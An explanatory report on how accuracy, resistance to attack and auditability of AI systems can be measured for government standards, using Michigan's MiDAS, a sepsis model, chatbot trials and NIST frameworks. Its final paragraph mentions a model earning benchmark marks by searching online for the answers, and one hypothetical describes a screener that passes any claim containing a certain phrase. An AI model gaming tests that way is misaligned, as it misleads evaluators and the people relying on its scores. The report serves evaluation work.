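# Measuring whether an AI model can be trusted: accuracy, resistance to attack, auditability, and the government standards that depend on them

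## What accuracy, resistance to attack and auditability mean

Governments that buy or regulate AI commonly require systems used for serious decisions to give accurate answers, resist attempts to subvert them, and leave enough of a record for an outsider to examine what they did. Governments can enforce these requirements only if someone can measure the properties. The methods for measuring them come from statistics, computer security, educational testing and auditing, and their application to AI is recent and unsettled. Many of the difficulties already appeared in a system that Michigan ran more than ten years ago, which was far simpler than anything a government would buy as AI today.

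Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. By 2015 it had wrongly accused over 34,000 people of fraud, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their homes, according to *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Burtell and Toner, 2024). The *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, issued by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in December 2020, described how the system worked. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between employers' reports and claimants' claims, and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records did not match. It treated claimants who missed the deadline (10 days online, 14 on paper) as having committed deliberate fraud. It could do the same to claimants who replied but ticked certain boxes, even if they said the mistake was innocent. The penalty was up to four times the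 overpayment. The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", since it only applied "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had supplied.

How often was it wrong, could people manipulate it, and could anyone establish afterwards why it had decided as it did?

On the error rate, the figure that stuck is 93 percent. It comes from a review of 22,427 cases, which FOX 17 reported in *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The final count, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), is less dramatic and more informative. Reviewers reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had reached alone, and 44 percent of another 22,589 in which an investigator had also taken part. (85 percent of 40,195 is about 34,200, which is probably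 where "over 34,000" comes from. If so, the number counts cases, and one person could have several.)

These figures cover only the people MiDAS accused, so they can't be used to estimate how many frauds it missed. The state added that in most of the reversals the claimant had received money they had no right to, but had not meant to cheat, so MiDAS would score much better if judged on detecting overpayments. It could not detect fraud, which requires intent, because the court found that nothing in its programming could determine whether a claimant had intended to mislead. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, reports that in 72 percent of the reversals to that date, the agency had spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks and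 concluded that the claimant was working while drawing benefits. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often would not do. Some findings were therefore reversed because nobody could prove the accusation, which doesn't necessarily mean it was wrong.

The state's reviews did not cover whether a dishonest claimant could have beaten MiDAS. The design suggests that one could, at least at the questionnaire, because anyone who learned which boxes counted as intent could tick others. Better evidence comes from Fraud Manager, a screening tool the same agency used in 2020. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA releases report on potential fraud exposure* (2020), the agency switched off many of the tool's filters that April because they were catching too many legitimate claims, and for about six weeks a sequencing error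 let some first payments go out before any screening. Criminals were filing claims in bulk at the time. According to an Associated Press report on the American Bankruptcy Institute's site, likely imposter fraud made up 9.7 percent of payments between March and October 2020, compared with 0.46 percent in a later year. The missing filters cannot explain the whole difference, since several other checks had also been loosened because of the pandemic.

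The reasons for MiDAS's decisions were hard to establish afterwards. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that neither the agency nor the state could offer evidence for the accusations when lawyers began to contest them. A Detroit Free Press investigation, which Government Technology reprinted as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, found signs that the agency had lost or corrupted records while moving them off a 30-year-old mainframe. One appeal went back to the agency because its original decision was "unable to be re-created". MiDAS did keep a log of sorts, which marked automatic steps with the word "batch". In claimant Kristen Mendyk's case, an agency witness gave the opinion that a human examiner had made the fraud determinations. But the log had "batch" against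 status changes made seconds apart, some time between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and that label gave the judge grounds to doubt the agency's account.

### The three properties

*Accuracy* is how close a model's results are to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". This wording comes from an international definition that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, adopts in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). Accepted values matter when nobody can look up the truth, such as whether a claimant meant to deceive. A tester then has to accept somebody's finding, perhaps an investigator's or a judge's, and the accuracy figure measures agreement with that finding.

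*Resistance to attack* is the opposite of adversarial susceptibility, which is how easily someone can make a system misbehave by choosing its inputs. It differs from what NIST calls robustness, the ability to keep up performance under a variety of circumstances. A smudged scan of a payslip puts robustness to the test. A payslip that a fraudster has altered again and again until it passes puts resistance to the test. One can sample smudges at roughly the rate they occur, whereas an attacker goes looking for the rare input that works and then uses it every time. (NIST's own heading, "secure and resilient", is wider and takes in matters such as the theft of a model or its training data.)

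*Auditability* has no single agreed definition. For AI agents (systems that carry out chains of actions on their own), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that decisions and actions stay "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". *Auditable Agents* (2026) breaks this into five questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. The paper treats all five as necessary, so an audit that lacks any of the required evidence cannot reach a verdict. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) quotes a broader definition that also includes explainability and understandability.

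In its narrower sense, which is more useful for measurement, auditability is the degree to which an outsider can later establish what a system did, on what inputs, in which version and under whose authority. For MiDAS, that information would have been enough to recover the reason for a decision as well, because the reason was a branch of a logic tree. With a neural network, an auditor may run the same version on the same input, get the same output, and still not know why the network produced it.

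"Under whose authority" also covers decisions made before the individual case. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a closely related idea, traceability, as linking outcomes to design choices, data and responsible parties. In Michigan, no log of an individual claim would show that a consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended both spreading wages and ending what it saw as staff reluctance to find fraud.

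A system can have any one of these properties without the others. If an agency chooses claims to investigate by a lottery on a sealed machine, nothing a claimant writes can influence the draw, so the system is about as resistant to manipulation as possible. But it is no more accurate than chance, and if the agency wipes the machine every night, there is nothing to audit. If the agency instead flagged everyone who failed to answer a letter within ten days, and accurately logged each letter and date, an auditor could reconstruct every flag. But many of the flags would fall on people who had moved house, and a fraudster could avoid being flagged by replying. A model can also be accurate without being resistant to attack or auditable. It might separate honest claims from clumsy frauds almost perfectly but let through any claim that contains a certain phrase, and its supplier might replace it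 every week without keeping old versions.

These properties are logically independent, but in practice a failure in one can weaken another or make it harder to measure. Michigan's agency turned off its filters because they raised too many false alarms, so poor accuracy weakened security. The later reviewers could not determine how many accusations were wrong because the weekly wage records were missing.

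### What exactly gets measured

A *model* is the component that turns an input into an output. The *system under test* is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and settings, as its owner would deploy it. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, notes that a complete software system will most likely include parts that are not AI, and that writers are often unclear about where people fit in. It uses "AI system" for the single AI component, whereas here "system" means the whole, so it is worth checking what a test report means by the word.

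A tester who ran MiDAS's logic trees on clean, complete files might well have found that they executed exactly as written. But the accusations also depended on a faulty data import, on faxed documents stored in an archive MiDAS could not read, and on a questionnaire that did not warn claimants that failing to respond would count as fraud. Staff were also part of the system, and they applied the same logic trees. That may be one reason 44 percent of the findings with an investigator involved did not hold up, though these were different cases from the automatic ones, so the two rates are not a controlled comparison.

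A similar gap separates a property from a test score. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, give the example of a claim about "mathematical reasoning" that rests on accuracy at answering a set of maths problems. Evaluators observe the score and infer the property from it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper about testing people, sets out the steps of such an inference in a form that also works well for AI models. The steps go from a performance to a score, from that score to performance on all similar tasks, from there to performance in the real setting, and then to a decision, and each step can fail even if the others hold.

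Measurement theory has two words for what can go wrong. *Validity* means measuring the right thing. *Reliability* means getting the same reading when one measures again. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) ties them to two kinds of error, which one can write as a sum:

observed score = true value of the property + systematic error + random error

Averaging over repeated tests shrinks random error, which is a problem of reliability, but not systematic error, which is a problem of validity. Khadija Cole, one of the Michigan claimants, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. She argued, plausibly given so regular a figure, that the wage-spreading rule had produced it. If she was right, the calculation was perfectly reliable, because it would return $733.45 every time it was run on the same data. It was still not valid, because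 it averaged her wages over a longer period when the question was what she had earned in each week.

Validity also depends on how people interpret and use scores, and is not a property of the test itself, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. A mismatch in wage records might be a valid reason to telephone a claimant, but it is not a valid finding of intent. CSG had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions, for an examiner to review. Current tests of AI agents have a similar problem, because "success" may cover whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected policy and whether it was right to commit to an action. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that a single evaluator may track these to very different degrees, so two evaluators can each be consistent and still disagree. Working out how to establish construct validity, the match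 between a test and the property it is meant to measure, is a large part of deciding what accuracy should mean for a particular use.

NIST also uses "reliability" to mean an AI system's ability to perform as required, without failure, over a given time. A measurement can be reliable even if the system it measures is not, and buyers often need such a measurement.

### The comparison with drinking water

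Burtell and Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, use tap water to explain the problem of standards. Everyone agrees that water should be safe, but that agreement is useless until someone can say what might make water unsafe, how to test for it, and what test result is acceptable. Working out the answers took decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency now lists contaminants, with detection methods and a permitted concentration for each.

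According to Burtell and Toner, what AI lacks depends on the problem. Testers can often detect that a system fails in unfamiliar conditions, but developers cannot reliably fix it. There are many ways to detect and reduce bias, but little guidance on which are valid. In 2024, they thought there was almost no way to measure how persuasive a chatbot is. NIST had published links to dozens of tools, which they compare to a water-safety website that lists brands of test kit. Research has continued since, but Keller and colleagues, writing later at NIST, still list as open questions how to establish construct validity (that a test measures what it is meant to measure) and how well tests before deployment predict results afterwards.

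The main limit of the comparison, which the paper acknowledges, is that water has much the same use everywhere, while AI systems do not. A system that processes applications for housing assistance should not face the same tests as one that recognises wildlife in photographs. The paper does not conclude that each agency should work out its own standards alone, which seems right given what happened when Michigan's agency did so.

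Testing an AI model differs from testing water for lead in other ways. An attacker, unlike lead, changes its behaviour to get past the test. A sample of tap water represents a great deal of similar water, but a supplier can replace a model overnight, leaving last month's result describing a model no longer in use. Auditability depends on the records the operator keeps and has no counterpart in a water sample. The acceptable level is also harder to agree on, because a screener that misses fewer frauds will usually accuse more innocent people, and toxicology offers no way to weigh missed frauds against false accusations.

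### Where the three properties sit in NIST's framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Three are single qualities: safety, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The other four are pairs: validity with reliability, security with resilience, accountability with transparency, and explainability with interpretability. (Burtell and Toner count eleven because they count each half of a pair separately.) Accuracy falls under "valid and reliable", which NIST treats as the base for the rest. Resistance to attack falls mostly under "secure and resilient". Auditability is not listed, but it is closest to "accountable and transparent". NIST is revising the framework, partly because the White House told it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to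 remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. However, a NIST concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure still builds on the same characteristics.

Fairness and privacy need their own methods, and this report covers them only where they conflict with accuracy, resistance to attack or auditability. For example, a screener could be accurate overall, hard to fool and thoroughly logged, yet still make most of its false accusations against people who write poor English. The log would also hold sensitive information about people who had lost their jobs.

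So a system can do well on accuracy, resistance to attack and auditability and still not be trustworthy. NIST says trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, concludes that researchers concentrate on technical attributes at the expense of social ones, and that the meaning of "trustworthiness" is itself in dispute. MiDAS supports the criticism of this technical focus, because it would have broken federal regulations even if it had never made a mistake. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, records that the federal Department of Labor found in November 2015 that letting a computer decide fraud cases broke those regulations.

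### An invented claims screener

Real systems seldom come with all the figures needed for a worked calculation, so the state agency in this example and all its figures are invented. The agency receives 100,000 claims for unemployment benefit a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, a base rate of 2 percent.

The agency's screener is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that reads and writes ordinary prose. The model reads the claim form, the employer's wage report and any letters or documents the claimant uploads, after a filter rejects damaged files. It works from written instructions and can look up past wages with a search tool. For each claim, it decides whether to raise a flag, states its confidence between 0 and 100 percent, and writes a paragraph of reasons. A flag sends the claim to an examiner but does not stop payment. The examiner must contact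 the claimant before making any finding of fraud, and the examiners have time for about 5,000 flagged claims a year. The supplier updates the model every few months.

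## Deciding what accuracy should mean for a particular use

A supplier might truthfully advertise the hypothetical claims screener as 95 percent accurate. The agency would learn very little from that figure until it had decided what the screener is for, what counts as a right answer, which mistakes matter most, what it has to beat, and which claims to test it on.

### The use and the target

In the glossary to a trial of AI testing methods, NIST (2025) defines context as a combination of users, goals, tasks, resources and surroundings, including social and organisational ones. The agency using the screener could describe its context on a page, including that claimants photograph some documents on a phone and write some in languages other than English. The page should also record that payment continues after a flag. If a later manager lets a flag suspend payment, a false flag will do much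 more harm, so the old test results will no longer show whether the screener is good enough, even though the model is the same.

The agency also has to define "fraud," which could mean any overpayment, an overpayment that an examiner believes was deliberate, or a finding that has survived an appeal. Michigan's reviews showed how much these definitions differ, since most of the claimants whose fraud findings were reversed had still been overpaid.

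Hospitals have run into the same problem. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model and got worse results than Epic had. One of them said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, a definition he called imprecise and "not the one that is clinically meaningful". A billing code shows what a hospital charged for, and a model could predict it well without helping a doctor recognise sepsis in time.

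In practice, establishing construct validity starts with choosing between such definitions and justifying the choice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 78.2 percent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 percent of the benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity. An agency therefore can't assume that a benchmark called "fraud detection" covers the kind of fraud the agency deals with.

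### What the errors cost

Suppose that in a quiet year only 1,000 of the agency's 100,000 claims are fraudulent, half the usual number. The screener catches 90 percent of these and clears 95 percent of the honest claims. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

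*Sensitivity* is the share of fraudulent claims that the screener flags, here 90 percent. *Specificity* is the share of honest claims that it clears, here 95 percent. An examiner reviewing a flagged claim needs to know the *precision*, which is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent. Here that is 900 out of 5,850, or 15.4 percent, so eleven of every thirteen flagged claims are honest. Precision is low because the base rate of fraud is low. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5 percent of them produces 4,950 false alarms, far more than the 900 frauds caught.

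Overall accuracy, the share of all claims that the screener gets right, is 94.95 percent. A rule that flags nobody scores 99 percent.

The screener may still be useful. Compared with flagging nobody, it catches 900 frauds and raises 4,950 false flags, or 5.5 false flags for each fraud caught. Leaving aside running costs, it is worth having if missing one fraud is more than 5.5 times as bad as flagging one honest claimant. In the invented agency, a false flag takes up about an hour of an examiner's time and puts the claimant through an unpleasant phone call, while a missed fraud might cost thousands of dollars, so the screener is probably worth having. But under MiDAS, a false flag could lead straight to a heavy penalty. An accusation could then cost an honest claimant more than a missed fraud cost the state, in which case a screener with the same sensitivity and specificity would do more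 harm than good.

Statistics can't supply the right ratio, because the state's fund bears the cost of one error and claimants bear much of the cost of the other. The agency can still write down its ratio before it sees any results, which makes it harder to change later to suit a system it already wants to buy. It also has to decide how to count claims the screener gives no answer on, for example because the filter rejected a damaged file. If testers leave those claims out, the measured accuracy overstates how well the screener serves claimants.

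### What the screener has to beat

Flagging nobody is an easy baseline to beat in practice, whatever its accuracy. A more demanding baseline is a simple rule, such as flagging every claim where the claimant's wages and the employer's report differ by more than a set amount. Suppose this rule catches 700 of the 1,000 frauds and wrongly flags 4 percent of honest claims, or 3,960. It raises 4,660 flags with a precision of 15.0 percent, almost the same as the screener's. The screener catches 200 more frauds but wrongly flags 990 more honest claims.

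The examiners' limited time removes most of that advantage. They can check all 4,660 claims the rule flags, but only 5,000 of the 5,850 the screener flags. If they pick those 5,000 at random, they will find about 769 frauds, 69 more than with the rule. They could find more by starting with the claims the model flags with the highest stated confidence, provided those claims are more likely to be fraudulent. The agency might reasonably decide that 69 more frauds a year don't justify using a language model that its supplier changes every few months.

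The agency's current staff are another baseline, and the agency should measure them on the same claims and against the same definition of fraud. It shouldn't assume they are right, given how many of the Michigan investigators' findings were overturned on review.

The comparison closest to the planned use is between staff working alone and staff working with the system. The model's own score is not enough to predict how well staff will do with it. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. The model did well alone, but access to it did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Examiners might likewise ignore good flags, or trust bad ones because the reasons given are well written.

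Such a trial also needs a sensible outcome measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of outcomes that cover only the part of a task AI makes easier, and of scores that rise because AI makes the work longer or more fluent. If the agency graded its examiners' case notes, the screener might well raise the grades without helping the examiners find more fraud.

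### Choosing the metric and the form of the answer

Overall accuracy gives a missed fraud and a false flag equal weight, though almost nobody thinks they are equally bad. A better main measure for this agency might be the number of frauds examiners find in the 5,000 claims they have time to review, reported with the number of honest claimants they inconvenience. Sensitivity and specificity are still useful for predicting what will happen if the base rate changes.

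The answer format testers require can also change the score. An earlier study reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, advised less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6 percent of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that this was 33 of 64 responses to variants of four written cases. The test also made the chatbot choose a letter from A to D and did not allow it to ask questions.

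Fraile Navarro and colleagues first used their own asthma emergency scenario to test five other models, 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of the 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 runs when picking a letter and in all 25 when answering freely. Two Claude models recommended it in every run in both formats.

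The second half of the paper gives evidence against the conclusion that free text reveals what a model really knows. On the original study's 60 cases, six models scored 81.8 percent with the exam-style prompt and 78.7 percent when a patient-style message invited a free answer. They did best, at 84.4 percent, when the message was patient-style but they had to answer with a letter. On the four emergency cases, measured under-triage was 17 percent with the exam-style prompt and 50 percent with free text. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the judges had scored as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now".

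Since neither format is the true one, it makes sense to test the output that people will act on. For the screener, that means deciding in advance how to score a claim that the model leaves unflagged even though it writes in its reasons that somebody should check the payslip. If examiners never see the reasons for unflagged claims and the claim turns out to be fraudulent, the test should count it as a miss.

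### Where the test cases come from

Suppose the supplier tests the screener on 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 honest claims. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it flags 900 of the fraudulent claims and 50 of the honest ones, so its precision is 900 out of 950, or 94.7 percent. The supplier could truthfully report this figure, but the agency's examiners would find that only 15.4 percent of their flagged claims were fraudulent.

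There is a good reason to build such a test set. A random sample of 1,000 claims from the quiet year would contain only about ten frauds, too few to estimate sensitivity with any confidence. The mistake lies in carrying the precision over. Instead one should carry over sensitivity and specificity, and calculate precision for the base rate that the system will meet:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

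At the agency's usual base rate of 2 percent, this gives a precision of 26.9 percent. Real base rates can move much further than that. Michigan's payments had two levels of imposter fraud, 0.46 percent and 9.7 percent. If the share of fraudulent claims rose from the lower level to the higher, the screener's precision would rise from about 8 percent to about 66 percent without any change to the model.

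The formula works only if the fraudulent and honest claims in the test resemble those in the field. A tester who fills the honest half with tidy, complete files will overstate specificity. The agency's own archive is also unrepresentative, because it holds findings mainly for claims that somebody chose to investigate. To learn about the frauds that everyone missed, the agency has to draw some claims at random and investigate them fully, which is expensive and bothers honest claimants.

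Benchmark builders often use whatever cases are easy to get. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3 percent of benchmarks relied entirely on readily available data, another 27.0 percent relied on it partly, and 17.1 percent used some random sampling. One example in the review is maths questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions would not predict its accuracy on larger numbers.

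### A sepsis model in other hospitals

The 2021 University of Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model covered over 38,000 hospitalisations. According to Patient Safety Solutions' summary, the model raised alerts on 18 percent of all patients and still missed 67 percent of those who had sepsis. Its specificity was 83 percent and its precision 12 percent. These percentages imply that 6 to 7 percent of patients had sepsis. By the same arithmetic as for the screener, the model classified roughly 80 percent of patients correctly, and a rule that never raised an alert would have been correct for about 93 percent.

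Results elsewhere varied widely. Researchers often summarise the performance of such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of this first version.

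Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They suggest that the first version may have done badly partly because of its non-clinical definition of sepsis, and partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. (A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. A fraud screener that could read examiners' notes would have a similar unfair advantage in a test.)

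The new version was better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the company's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 held up fairly well. Precision was still low. With the alert level set at each site to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, but a precision of only 20 percent, while Oregon Health & Science University had an AUC of 0.85 and a precision of 26 percent. Oregon's precision was higher mainly because sepsis was over three times as common among its patients.

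These figures leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. This removed 30.1 percent of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, and the model had no reliable score for any of them. The definition of sepsis also required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a case that every doctor missed was not counted as sepsis. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model locally, and because the results are so uneven, hospitals probably have little else to rely on.

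### Chatbots and people with symptoms

The sepsis scores changed with the patients and with the definition of sepsis. In February 2026, Andrew Bean, who led the benchmark review, published a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine* that tested language models on the same cases with and without a user. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. When the researchers gave these directly to three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), the models identified the conditions in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026).

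The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in these situations, and randomly assigned them to use one of the models or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. People who used a model identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group.

The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely, which gave some idea why. People often left out facts that mattered, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. One participant with the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage described the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to go to hospital. Another described a "terrible" headache, and the model suggested lying down in a dark room.

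The second test seems fair if the chatbot's job is to advise the public, even though nobody had given the models all the facts. Lumley (2026) argues in *Medical chatbots* that learning what to ask a layperson is an important part of a doctor's training. If the chatbot's job were to advise doctors who had already taken a history, the direct test would be a closer match, although Goh and colleagues' results with physicians are a reason not to rely on it even then.

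The trial's participants were not ill, and far more capable models have since replaced all three that it tested, so the size of the gap may well be out of date. The models were also mediocre on their own, scoring 56.3 percent on the right course of action. But the argument for testing with users doesn't depend on the exact size of the gap. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) compares such tests to clinical trials of new medicines and calls for them before deployment.

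### NIST's two attempts at testing in context

NIST has tried to build differences of this kind into testing through its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which began with a pilot. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing. *Model testing* checks claimed abilities, *red teaming* has people try to make the system misbehave, and *field testing* looks at what happens when people use it normally. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel.

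Model testing of the meal planner used a fixed list of requests, such as hamburgers for someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to get forbidden ingredients into the recipes. Field testers planned a meal to suit their own needs, then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators judged 508 conversations, and NIST combined their judgements with the testers' answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk.

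One meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in the field. Scores for one of the television applications rose across the same tests, from 2.29 to 3.55 to 4.29. NIST warns against comparing different applications, but each application's score clearly depended on the test used. An agency that ran only the fixed prompts of model testing would have worried most about the meal planner and perhaps approved the television application.

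Much of ARIA depends on judgement. In the three examples that NIST printed, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels, which gives the meal planner 6.30. An average would have given it 4.16. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method of combining scores, accepts that such choices can affect results. It says that without better ways to express uncertainty, the method suits describing systems more than comparing them. When NIST asked annotators whether an application had broken its rules, they answered "unable to determine" 111 times out of 741. In the pilot, NIST decided which questions would count towards which property only after testing, although it may do this at the design stage in future.

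The scenarios are also substitutes. Keeping a plot twist secret stands in for protecting private or dangerous information, and it may be a poor substitute. An agency would need its own evidence that a system that doesn't reveal the end of a television series will also protect a claimant's bank details. NIST does not offer ARIA as a certification. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that later versions will let agencies adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk.

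The second attempt leaves more open still. In August 2026 NIST published a draft for comment, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), whose name comes from "test, evaluation, verification and validation". It contains a method for designing an assessment, with no standard list of tests. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages, which one can try out on the screener:

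1. *Articulate and organise.* The agency states what it wants to find out, such as whether examiners would catch more fraud with the screener than with the wage rule.
2. *Define and construct.* It decides what to measure and how, including its definition of fraud and its sample of claims.
3. *Apply and measure.* It runs the tests.
4. *Synthesise and interrogate.* It works out what the results mean for the decision to buy, and what they leave uncertain.

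Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, thinks this flexibility is a strength, and warns organisations against announcing that a system has "passed TEVV". The warning matters for governments too, because two agencies could take the same screener through all four stages in good faith and easily reach opposite conclusions. One might count any overpayment as fraud and compare the screener with flagging nobody, while the other counts only deliberate fraud and compares it with the wage rule. A law requiring agencies to follow the framework would make them write down their reasons, which would have helped Michigan's agency, but it would not set how accurate a screener has to be.

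## Calculating accuracy and stating how uncertain it is

Suppose the agency has settled its definition of fraud and tests the screener on 500 confirmed frauds. The screener flags 450, so its measured sensitivity is 90 percent. Another 500 frauds of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different figure, and retesting the same 500 on another day might too. The agency needs to know how much the figure could vary before relying on it.

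NIST's guidance on producing such figures is a draft called AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations, tests in which software puts a fixed set of questions to a model and scores the answers. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), divides the work into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and the list of updates from the responsible NIST centre showed no final version in early December. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft from the centre in November.

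*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft. The Network, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US and Britain, completed the document in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The advice is for outside evaluators who run existing tests, and doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results.

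### Setting objectives and choosing tests

According to the Network, testers should write down what the evaluation is for, including which errors matter most, before looking for tests. They then have to check that a benchmark can distinguish between the competing systems. If every screener on the market scores between 97 and 99 percent, the test is *saturated*, and the remaining differences may come from a few badly worded questions. A test that is far too hard is equally unhelpful. The Network also advises reading some test items by hand and checking for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

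A less obvious mistake is to choose measures because software can score them. Software can easily check whether the screener's flag matches the final finding on a claim. Checking whether its paragraph of reasons is fair to the claimant is much harder, so a hurried tester will probably skip it, even though examiners will read the reasons before they call anyone. The Network therefore treats automatic grading as a design decision that testers should justify.

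Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticises the draft's objectives as too narrow. It argues that reliability should be a separate objective, because two systems with the same accuracy can differ widely in reliability. Reliability includes whether a system gives the same result when it repeats a task.

### Running the tests

Testers usually adjust a system's instructions before they measure it, since a badly worded prompt can hide a model's abilities. If they adjust and measure on the same cases, they will tend to keep changes that happen to suit those cases, and the score will be too high. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five cases for trying things out, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent, which nobody looks at beforehand, for the final evaluation.

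With 500 frauds, that would leave only 100 to 150 for the final figure. The margin of error, calculated by the method explained below, would then be about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 2.6 if all 500 were used. The Network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that absolute numbers matter more. An agency that uses the supplier's instructions unchanged has little to tune, so it could sensibly keep most of its cases for the final test.

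Choosing the supplier with the highest score raises the same problem. Suppose ten suppliers offer screeners that each have a true catch rate of 90 percent, and each screener is tested on a different set of 500 frauds. The highest of the ten scores will be about 92 percent on average, purely by luck. The agency should test the chosen screener again on new cases before it writes any figure into a contract.

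Testers also need to test the same system that will be deployed. Different companies may host the same model with different settings, sometimes in a degraded form, so testers should record the host as well as the version. They also need full logs, which can reveal problems that an average score hides. For example, a model might lose marks for putting its answer in the wrong format, or gain them by searching for the benchmark's answers online. The Network recommends starting with small runs and reading the transcripts, especially the failures, before paying for the full test.

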